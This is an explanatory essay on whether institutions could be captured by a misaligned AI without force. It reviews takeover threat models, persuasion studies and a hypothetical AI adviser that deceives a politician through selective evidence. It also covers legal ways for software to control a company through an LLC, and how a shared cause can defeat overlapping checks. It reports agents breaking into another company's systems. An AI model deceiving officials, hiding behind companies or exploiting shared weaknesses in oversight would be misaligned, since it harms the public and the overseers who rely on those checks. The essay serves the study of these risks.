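# Would human institutions resist capture by an AI that used no physical force?

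## What would it mean for an AI to capture an institution without force?

Institutional capture by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome in which an AI system steers the decisions of a government, company or court while the institution's people and rules formally stay in place. It is part of a wider debate about AI takeover, which the philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes as AI systems seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. Many takeover stories involve weapons, sabotage or robots, but in this version the AI talks to people, pays them and makes itself useful. Some researchers think this could be enough. Sceptics answer that institutions already have defences against humans who try the same thing. The fullest sceptical statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash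 Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

### The terms

An institution is an organisation or a lasting set of rules that makes binding decisions. Examples include a planning office that grants or refuses building permits, and an election. An institution is captured when it keeps its form and powers but reliably serves an outside interest against its stated purpose. If the planning office approves every application from one developer, however bad the plans, while its forms, hearings and stamps stay the same, the developer has captured it. A single bought permit would not be enough, because capture has to be reliable.

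An institution resists capture when it blocks the attempt, or detects and reverses it while reversal is still possible. A clerk who returns the developer's cash is resisting, and so is a town council that notices the pattern two years later, dismisses the officials and reopens the decisions. An institution absorbs capture when it takes in the captor's influence and keeps working under it, with no visible disruption to alert anyone. The planning office absorbs the developer's influence if its staff come to rely on the developer's free technical reports, stop commissioning their own, and never notice that their judgements have shifted.

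A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An example is a system built to settle customer complaints that instead closes them by wearing the customers out. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using software, accounts and messages. A usually harmless example is an agent that books a business trip by comparing flights, writing to the hotel and paying with the company card.

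### Three routes, and a fourth case that differs from them

An AI taking the outside route holds no post in the institution. Like a human lobbyist or briber, it writes to officials, argues with them, offers them money or business, or pays for a campaign. For example, an AI agent could earn money through a trading account and hire a lobbying firm that never learns who its client is.

On the inside route, the institution gives the AI work, such as summarising files for a judge, drafting a minister's replies or ranking the factories that an inspector should visit. Officials still sign everything, and nobody has to agree to anything improper. The AI influences officials by choosing what they see and in what order, as a trusted private secretary does.

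Replacement can happen without anyone planning it. An institution replaces staff with AI because the AI is cheaper and faster, until few people there can follow or change the decisions. Researchers call the society-wide version gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, summarises their political end state as an AI-run bureaucracy that is effective but lacks democratic participation. Strictly, replacement becomes capture only when the decisions begin to serve something other than the institution's purpose, such as a target that the supplier's system happens to optimise.

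*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a distinction from an earlier *International AI Safety Report* between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions because their competitors do or because they trust the system. The outside route is active and replacement is passive. The inside route can start as passive and become active, as when an office delegates to a system it trusts and the system's advice later becomes biased. The routes therefore require different evidence. Laboratory tests of deceptive behaviour provide little evidence about replacement, and a ministry's purchasing habits provide little evidence about bribery.

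A human group that uses AI to seize power is a separate case, because the AI may obey perfectly and the outside interest is the group's own. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out, an aligned system by definition pursues human goals, and the people who control it could use it to take power covertly or to manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), such people include those already in office, who might turn automated armed forces on their own state. The difference matters for defence because human plotters can go to prison and lose their allies, but they also start with legal standing, property and often a post, all of which an AI lacks by default.

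The line between capture by an AI and capture by people using one is not always clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that humans could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the possibility that if rival campaigns all use the most persuasive AI available, power could flow to the companies that supply it. An institution might then serve a supplier, a misaligned system or both, and outsiders could have trouble telling which.

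### Why leave force out?

Weapons require things that people can monitor. Someone planning an attack with a pathogen needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and a robot army needs factories. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this when they argue that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against bioterrorists who use AI. Influence has no comparable bottleneck because it passes through conversations, contracts and votes, which an institution needs in order to work. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides power in society into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and only the last of these is force.

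AI companies' own precautions have a similar focus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which commonly commit them to testing for dangerous abilities before deciding on safeguards. Nearly all the frameworks list biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or both, while three (those of Google, NVIDIA and G42) list manipulation or persuasion.

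Ordinary channels also hide intent. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving away access. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the harm depends on how the email is combined with other steps. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream, in mail filters, secure software and staff training. An official who reads a persuasive memo faces much the same problem, but no filter exists to separate honest advice from dishonest advice.

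"Without force" describes only how the AI gains its influence over an institution. The institution can still use force, since courts have bailiffs and ministries have police. If an AI captured a tax authority, it would apply no force of its own, but the authority's officers could still seize a house.

### AI gaining power and humans losing it

Even if an AI gained a great deal of influence, humans would not necessarily lose any. Bales observes that most writing on takeover tries to show that AI systems might acquire vast power, but neglects the further claim that this would disempower humans. A quick argument seems to establish that claim: whenever one party gains power another loses it, AI systems will gain power, so humans will probably lose it.

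Bales finds an equivocation here. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, and that is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. But power-to need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients gain too. What always has a loser is illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination. (Legitimate power-over may have none, as when a basketball coach drills a willing team.)

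So the claim about humans needs its own argument, and Bales separates three losses that such an argument might establish: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The case for either of these last two depends largely on how broad the AI's goals are. A system that seeks ever more money, with no limit on when or how, might have much more use for a ministry than one that only has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute.

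The case for disempowerment is simplest if force is an AI's best means of using human labour and removing human threats. Bales doubts that it is, because force invites retaliation, people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and trade may take fewer resources than war. An AI might still gain power over people through economic levers and manipulation, but Bales says this makes the argument more complex, and its proponents would have to explain why these methods would disempower anyone.

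Capture could be that explanation. A captured institution works against its stated purpose, so the people who relied on that purpose have lost something, even if nobody threatened them and they are no poorer. An AI that owned half a stock exchange but captured no institution would not have harmed anyone in this way. Bales also cautions, however, that an AI has reason to seek power over humans only while it is strong enough to get it and still has something to gain or fear from them. A system so powerful that it had nothing to gain or fear from humans might not try to capture institutions at all.

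### Capability, power and the sceptical case

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they dispute that power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment, must follow. They see loss of control as the result of a sequence in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems then escape human control. Researchers who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to think that nobody can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means trying to ensure that such systems do not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining power, through audits, monitoring, narrow access rights and the ordinary practice of making a system prove itself in minor work before trusting it with consequential decisions.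 In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

The researcher Katja Grace (2022) reaches a similar view by a different argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the oceans. The difference comes from what a society has accumulated, and a person's share of it depends on money, rights, allies and position. AI systems that own nothing, cannot vote and earn no wages would have a small share. But Grace acknowledges that such systems might be very persuasive, that nobody could stop them communicating, and that people might willingly hand them power.

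Institutions give out much of the money, rights and posts that turn capability into power. The sceptical case depends on this role, which is also why a captor would target them. An AI cannot remove an external limit by redesigning itself, but it might get an official to relax one.

The sceptics' position has shifted since 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, returned to safety at length after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called institutions an important source of stability that needs serious reform. One of the sceptics' original predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. That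 prediction looks weaker now that AI has beaten expert persuaders in text conversations, though those results do not settle whether AI would also do better at persuading people against their own interest. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, hold that even human-level AI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

The sceptical case against capture comes down to four claims, each with a main reply:

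- Institutions have overlapping checks, so a captor would have to defeat several of them. The reply is that one cause can defeat several checks together, for instance when ministry, auditor and court all rely on the same AI model.
- People inside institutions refuse improper requests and report them. Critics point to the long record of corruption, and to AI taking over the posts from which a person might have refused.
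- Regulators and courts act in the end, even if slowly. Against this stand regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and the chance that a late ruling changes nothing.
- Gaining influence takes time, and other people can see it happening. Critics reply that software works fast and in many copies, and that institutions hand work to machines so readily that the build-up may look like ordinary business.

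Narayanan and Kapoor concede parts of the replies. They describe regulators as slow to act on social media, and they warn that when many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit its weaknesses in all of them.

### What would count as evidence?

A case is evidence that institutions resist capture if someone tried to capture one and its staff or overseers stopped the attempt or reversed it in time. A conviction after ten years counts if the court can still reopen the old decisions, but it counts for little if the captor has meanwhile rewritten the law or become the only supplier the ministry can use. An attempt that failed because the captor was clumsy is also weak evidence, since a more skilled attempt might have succeeded.

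A case supports absorption if an institution's decisions shifted towards an outside interest while its procedures ran as before and nobody raised an alarm. Detecting this requires examining the decisions themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as the capacity to undergo shocks "while retaining essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks, and therefore identity", a definition they take from Marchant and Stevens's work on governing new technologies. An institution that absorbs a captor keeps its structure but loses its function, so a study that only checked whether courts were open and elections were held on time would wrongly count it as resilient.

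An institution can use AI heavily without being absorbed by it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. One can check for these in a particular office by asking whether an official can overrule the AI's recommendation, whether anyone ever does, and whether the office could get through a month without the system.

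The historical record contains only captures that somebody detected, so it shows that detection happens but not what share of captures are detected. The captors were also nearly all human. An AI could use their methods where those relied on something it could also have, such as money or expertise that the officials lacked. Captures that relied on family ties, old friendship or the fear of violence are much weaker evidence of what an AI could do.

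## What means of influence would an AI have, and what would it lack?

People who capture institutions without force rely on persuasion, money, helpers and legal standing (the ability to own property and sign contracts). An AI could try all of these. The evidence is strongest for persuasion, because researchers can test it in experiments. The debate about AI-controlled companies rests mostly on interpretations of company law.

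### Persuasion in one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, covering almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with either an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject, which gave the researchers a baseline to subtract from the other groups' results.

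AI out-persuaded every group of human persuaders, even though they had good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all been at least semifinalists in a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour.

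| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and practised against the AI that had beaten them. A tool also showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote more and cited more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

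When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the coached debaters' length and pace, it did no better than they did. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. The number of claims predicted persuasion well for both humans and machines. Whether the claims were true mattered less, and participants who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

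If the advantage comes from volume, an institution's procedures can reduce it. A hearing that gives each side ten minutes would probably remove much of it, but a planning officer who takes a developer's emails at all hours has no such protection.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This hardly matters for winning a vote next week, but capture has to be reliable. An AI that depended on persuasion would have to keep returning to the same people or, before the effect wore off, obtain decisions that are hard to undo.

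### Persuasion in ordinary use

Those participants had agreed to sit through an argument. In everyday life, an AI first has to bring up the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when it must wait for a chance to do so. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the voters into three groups.

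In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved that vote by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, covert argument did have a detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

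One reason for the difference was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention of it, even though the researchers had picked a topic close to everyday worries about work and money and paid people to hold ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the researchers also added economic news and suggested questions to the platform because so few users had seen the argument.

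The mentions that did reach users had little effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that users who saw the argument shifted their views about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation, and that users who saw it more often shifted no further. A passing remark may be much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

Some users sensed that the chatbot had been altered. On average, users rated the altered version as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. They knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users. The researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, which might work better.

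This is good evidence against one path to capture, in which an AI shifts an electorate by slipping arguments into everyday chats. It is weaker evidence about officials. A housing official who uses an AI at work asks it about housing all day, which gives it the chances to argue about the subject that the chatbot lacked. A briefing on the official's own subject is also more like the long open conversation than the passing remark. But the official can check the briefing against a file, colleagues and training. Neither team tested people making real decisions for an institution.

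### The sceptics' prediction

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will have little room to outperform trained people at persuading others against their own interest, especially when those people work in teams with simple software tools. They argue that much of the outcome in persuasion depends on chance and that trained people already do nearly as well as anyone could. In chess, by contrast, human limits are so severe that machines far surpass people.

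The experiments weaken the argument that humans are already near the ceiling of persuasion, since trained persuaders fell well short of it, at least in text. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that humans are slow but consider speed irrelevant in most areas. In these conversations, however, the AI's lead disappeared once it lost its advantage in speed and length.

People give up nothing by agreeing with a stranger about a policy, so the part about self-interest needs a different test. The nearest thing to one is the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence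 more.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted this kind of result when commenting on an earlier evaluation in which people could give up £20. They pointed out that people often donate to charity unprompted, so a donation is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into something dangerous. The human persuaders also worked alone, so nobody has tested the AI against the teams in the prediction. A fair test would ask people to risk something they value, such as a job, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one.

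The prediction does a great deal to protect institutions from bribery, because an official who takes a bribe risks prison. It offers less protection against methods of capture that don't require anyone to act against their own interest.

### The trusted adviser

An official who takes good advice from a capable assistant is acting in their own interest. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI advisers in government, starts from this point. It argues that an AI is more likely to persuade as an adviser that has been right many times, and that a busy politician would be foolish to ignore, than as the salesman at the door people tend to imagine.

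In the essay's main example, the AI wants a politician to believe a false but plausible claim, that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately. A think tank report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents write in to demand the opposite of what the adviser recommended. When the politician asks the AI for evidence on the other side, the AI offers the weakest counterarguments available. Over a month, the claim seems to gain several independent confirmations, but all of them come from the same AI.

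An AI would only have to get people to accept claims slightly outside what they would normally believe. This doesn't require hypnotic powers or the ability to convince anyone that 1+1=3, which, according to the essay, an AI probably could not do. The AI may not even have to lie outright, since it could stress some evidence and leave out the rest.

The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments might adopt AI too slowly for it to have this access, but many officials already use it. The second is that people might resist beliefs that go against their incentives, but here the incentive is to believe the adviser with the best record, and a rival who trusts the AI will work faster than someone who checks everything. The third is that the truth might come out because people harmed by the lie would speak up or a second AI would contradict the first. The essay gives reasons to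 doubt this too, since an AI that filters a politician's reading can bury a correction, and a politician who sees two AIs disagree may assume that one made an ordinary mistake. It accepts that rival systems could help if they are positioned to catch each other's errors, and it recommends that governments avoid giving all their AI systems one large shared memory.

This argument is not based on an experiment, and it deliberately assumes the worst case, in which an AI is trying hard to deceive, possibly working with others. The persuasion studies provide mixed evidence for it. Participants who talked to an AI were poor at spotting false claims, which supports the argument, but they were strangers who had only a few minutes and no reason to check. However, users of the covertly altered chatbot noticed a slant even though it was mild.

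The AI can mislead the politician far more easily if all their facts pass through it. The longtime adviser is an independent source, so the AI in the example has a reason to discredit them. An office would be much harder to mislead in this way if it kept several such people and regularly asked them to check the AI's claims against original documents.

### Money, and a company to hold it

Much influence has to be paid for, including campaigns, lobbyists and staff. An AI cannot open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name, because the law recognises only persons, meaning humans and bodies such as companies. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that an ordinary American business form offers a way round this. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

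1. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member, which in an LLC means its owner.
2. That person gives the company an operating agreement, its internal rulebook, under which it does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software, and any machines it needs, to the company.
4. The person leaves, and the company has no members.

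The software is still not a legal person, but it now controls a company that is one, and through that company it can own property, make contracts and sue.

The lawyer Matt Scherer objects to the last step. He argues that courts would not let a company carry on after its only member had left, whatever the wording of the statutes. Bayern replies with a variant in which the founder sets up two companies, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, though not a human one. Alternatively, a company could keep its human members but require so many approvals for any change that they could never overrule the software in practice.

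Bayern adds that the method has to work in only one US state, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that registered it. Bayern (2019) concluded on an Oxford law blog that preventing such companies would take "nothing short of a fundamental overhaul of business law".

Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, thinks the method works and finds this alarming. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, lists what the software would gain in the United States, including privacy, lawyers, protection from unreasonable searches and the right to spend money on political campaigns. It could found more companies, put other software in charge of them, and hire people for any work that needs a body. Most state governments were registering companies for a fee without finding out who controlled them, so they could not tell which ones had no human in control.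 A company could also avoid one state's rules by moving to another. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison software.

An AI that wanted to capture an institution would find a company useful mainly as cover, because an official who gets a letter from a company has no particular reason to ask whether a human is behind it.

Bayern himself points out limits to the method. The company stays subject to outside law, so regulators can forbid its activities and a court can dissolve it. If someone sues it and it fails to hire a lawyer, it loses by default. The first step also needs a human founder, or an existing company, so an AI starting from nothing would need a person's help at least once.

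Some American states have since passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws may not apply to Bayern's method, because the legal person there is the company rather than the software, and every state already recognises companies.

A company also needs income. According to LoPucki, most commentators in 2018 already thought that software could run profitable businesses such as online gambling, data storage or vending machines. But when the AI company Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office in spring 2025, the shop lost money over about a month. Models have improved so much since then that this is poor evidence of what an AI agent could earn now. The charity experiment suggests that an AI could also raise money by asking for it, although people may give more readily to a famous charity than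 to an unknown company.

### Argentina's companies without humans

In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would explicitly permit what Bayern had found possible through a legal loophole. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes a new category of "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, that could hold assets and sign contracts without human shareholders.

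Even under this bill, the most autonomous type of company would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations when it was founded, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules applied.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing an accountable human creates the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, because the software would otherwise operate out of sight under existing law. Milei has a point, since a company on a public register is easier to find than one of LoPucki's anonymous ones. But the category helps only if the AI registers honestly, and a misaligned AI that wanted to hide could still use an ordinary company registered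 under a human's name.

The government then made a concession. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would have to name someone responsible for them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the responsible party could be either a human or a legal entity, and that the final wording was still to come. If one company may answer for another, the human in charge could be several steps away, much as in Bayern's arrangement of two companies that own each other. In September experts were still attacking the bill as a "laboratory of artificial impunity", a phrase Pessarini (2026) quotes in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*.

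The episode is a small piece of evidence for the sceptics. A government that wanted companies without humans met resistance in public hearings and retreated within about three months. But the proposal was made openly and carried the president's name, so its critics knew what to object to.

An AI might be able to take control of an ordinary company. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2016) warned that useful systems could make managers and board members complacent and end up in charge in practice. The company would still have human owners and directors, and every document would have a valid signature.

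### What an AI lacks, and what a human ally could supply

An AI needs chips, electricity and a data centre that belong to someone else, and whoever owns them can switch it off. The developer that controls access to the model can do the same, and a court can order either of them to do it. An AI with money could rent machines elsewhere, but it would then depend on a new owner, who would want a customer's name and regular payment. A bank or a court could also freeze its account, which is far easier than undoing the effect of a persuasive conversation. People who try to capture institutions face similar risks to their money, but they don't depend on machines that someone else can switch off.

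The AI could hold property through a company, but not public office. Normally, only human officials can legally sign permits or court judgments.

The third gap is trust, though it may be smaller than it looks. After a month of use, participants in the study by Velez and colleagues rated their trust in the chatbot at 3.4 out of 5, higher than their trust in AI generally. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not so far made it less persuasive. But people who accept an AI's argument about housing policy may still object to an AI that owns houses or decides who gets one. The reaction to Argentina's bill suggests many do. Distrust probably protects institutions better against an AI that openly asks for authority than against one that only gives advice.

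A human ally could fill several of these gaps by founding the company, opening the account, renting the servers and attending the meetings, and the AI would never have to reveal itself. Many helpers would not need to know whom they were helping. A freelancer hired online to deliver documents, for instance, could do the work in good faith. But such people hold no office in the institution, so they cannot use official powers on the AI's behalf. For that, the AI needs somebody who is already inside the institution or can get inside.

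Of the things an AI lacks, computers are the hardest for a human ally to supply. An ally can rent a server in their own name, but the data centre still belongs to a third party. The most useful ally here would be someone with authority at the developer or the computing provider, and few people hold such posts. A large and valuable customer base might protect the AI better than any individual, because the owner would lose money by switching the AI off.

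Depending on allies also carries risks. Leaders who commanded great loyalty have usually earned it in person, through shared danger or long acquaintance. An AI that works by text would have to rely on money, argument and usefulness instead. If it had only one front man, it would be in a weak position, because he would legally own all its assets. It could spread the work among many helpers and tell each of them little, but then it would have to coordinate people who don't know what they are working towards. Helpers who did know could demand a larger share or go to the police.

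## Do overlapping checks protect institutions?

An AI with money, good arguments and a few helpers might win over one office, but that is rarely enough. Suppose a developer captures a town's planning office. The council's auditor still reads the accounts, an appeals tribunal hears neighbours' objections, the regional government reviews large schemes, the local newspaper sends a reporter to the meetings, and rival developers complain when they lose. Sceptics expect a captor to fail because it would have to get past all five, and each approach gives somebody another chance to expose it.

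### The case for many checks

James Madison made the political version of this argument in 1788 in *Federalist No. 51*, reprinted by Teaching American History. He was defending the proposed constitution of the United States, and he did not want it to depend on the virtue of officeholders. Each branch of government would have the legal means to resist the others, and its members would have personal reasons to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also saw that such a check could fail if judges depended on the legislature for their pay, because their independence in everything else would then be "merely nominal".

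The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Public Administration Review* in 1969 that redundancy could make government more reliable. Reformers of public administration have often treated overlap between agencies as waste. Landau began with an airliner that landed safely despite a rudder problem because the pilot compensated by using other features of the aircraft. He called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and credited this redundancy for its reliability and adaptability.

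In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misaligned AI. They argue that existing checks on consequential decisions, such as financial controls and safety regulations, create "multiple layers of protection" against it. They also favor more overlap, with several regulators in a field, ideally competing, instead of one in charge of everything.

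Institutions have an advantage over aircraft parts because a failed attempt to corrupt one institution can put all the others on alert. A newspaper that learns of a bribe to the auditor, for example, will look harder at the tribunal. An AI that captured every institution in one country would also still face foreign governments with their own courts and investigators.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

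The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, quoted on the website Farnam Street, explained redundancy with a car that has two braking circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails in one emergency out of ten and the failures are independent, both fail in one out of a hundred.

The same multiplication applies to the five checks on the planning office. Suppose each check misses 20% of attempts at capture. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same attempt is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.032%, which is about one attempt in 3,000.

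Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from one cause that affects all five, perhaps a flawed technical report they all rely on. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each check still misses 20 attempts in every 100, so anyone who tested it alone would notice no difference. But in 2 of those 100 attempts, the shared cause makes all five checks miss. In the other 98, each check misses 18, and the chance that all five miss together is about 0.02%. The total is just over 2%, roughly 63 times the figure for independent checks.

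| Number of checks | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% |

Misses with a shared cause hardly affect the risk that all the checks fail together when there are two checks, but they account for almost all of that risk when there are five. Using ten checks instead of five adds no further protection. Halving the share of misses that have a shared cause would help much more, because it would cut the rate at which all the checks fail together to about 1%.

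The tenth is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that each check can stop the captor alone, but a newspaper cannot cancel a permit. If its story helps only when the tribunal acts on it, the two form a single check that fails if either one fails, and so misses 36% of attempts. The calculation also leaves out the alarm that one failed attempt can raise, which favours the sceptics.

Unlike a random brake failure, a captor can also look for the weakness the checks share and, if that weakness is permanent, use it every time. Even a captor that guessed blindly, with a 2% chance on each attempt, would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts, compared with about 1% against independent checks. A human briber could seldom fail 34 times and keep going, but an AI working through many unconnected front companies might. A captor also may not need to beat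 all the checks at once if it can buy them one at a time, as happened with most of Peru's checks in the 1990s.

### How extra safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards on nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less safe. One of his three reasons was that a shared cause can make backups fail together. The designer Don Norman, who recommends Sagan's article in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), gives the example of the DC-10, an airliner with several hydraulic lines that a single accident could cut. Landau's example of reliability was also an airliner, so the number of backup systems cannot explain the difference between the two cases.

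Sagan's other reasons concern how people can behave when they know about other safeguards. A guard with four colleagues on duty may watch less carefully, which Sagan calls social shirking. In the planning case, the tribunal might skim the technical evidence because the planning office has already reviewed it, while the planning office passes a doubtful scheme because it expects the tribunal to catch mistakes. People who feel protected may also take greater risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. For example, a council might let an AI system make payments because it knows that an auditor will look at the accounts.

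The strength of these effects is unclear. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn, who studies nuclear security, changed one assumption in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). If each additional guard instead takes away 15% of everyone's remaining effectiveness, the force never becomes useless. If the loss is 5%, a fairly small force is almost perfectly effective. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which assumption was right.

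Bunn also gave reasons why having more guards can help. A site with enough guards can require that nobody does a critical job alone. Against three attackers, one traitor is a serious problem in a force of five guards but should make little difference in a force of twenty. Guards are also more likely to fight if they expect to win. Perhaps officials are likewise more likely to object if they expect support from other offices.

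Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a simple security system using Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared causes made additional guards counterproductive, and shirking worsened the effect. Greater risk-taking did not make the system backfire. The simulation assumes Sagan's hypotheses, so it can suggest which one matters most if all are true, but it provides no evidence that guards behave this way.

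Every new check also gives an AI trying to capture an institution someone else to recruit. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. An AI system that audits every department would pose a similar risk because it would need access to all their files.

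### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

If the auditor, the tribunal and the newspaper all use AI to read planning files, the AI could cause all three checks to fail together. Buying AI from different companies would help only if the models fail on different cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different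 companies and had different designs. This is a problem for redundancy because every office will want the most accurate model it can get.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms used AI to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been rightly rejected. But an applicant who failed with one model was likely to fail with the others. Similarly, a fraudulent planning application that passed one model's check might pass the others.

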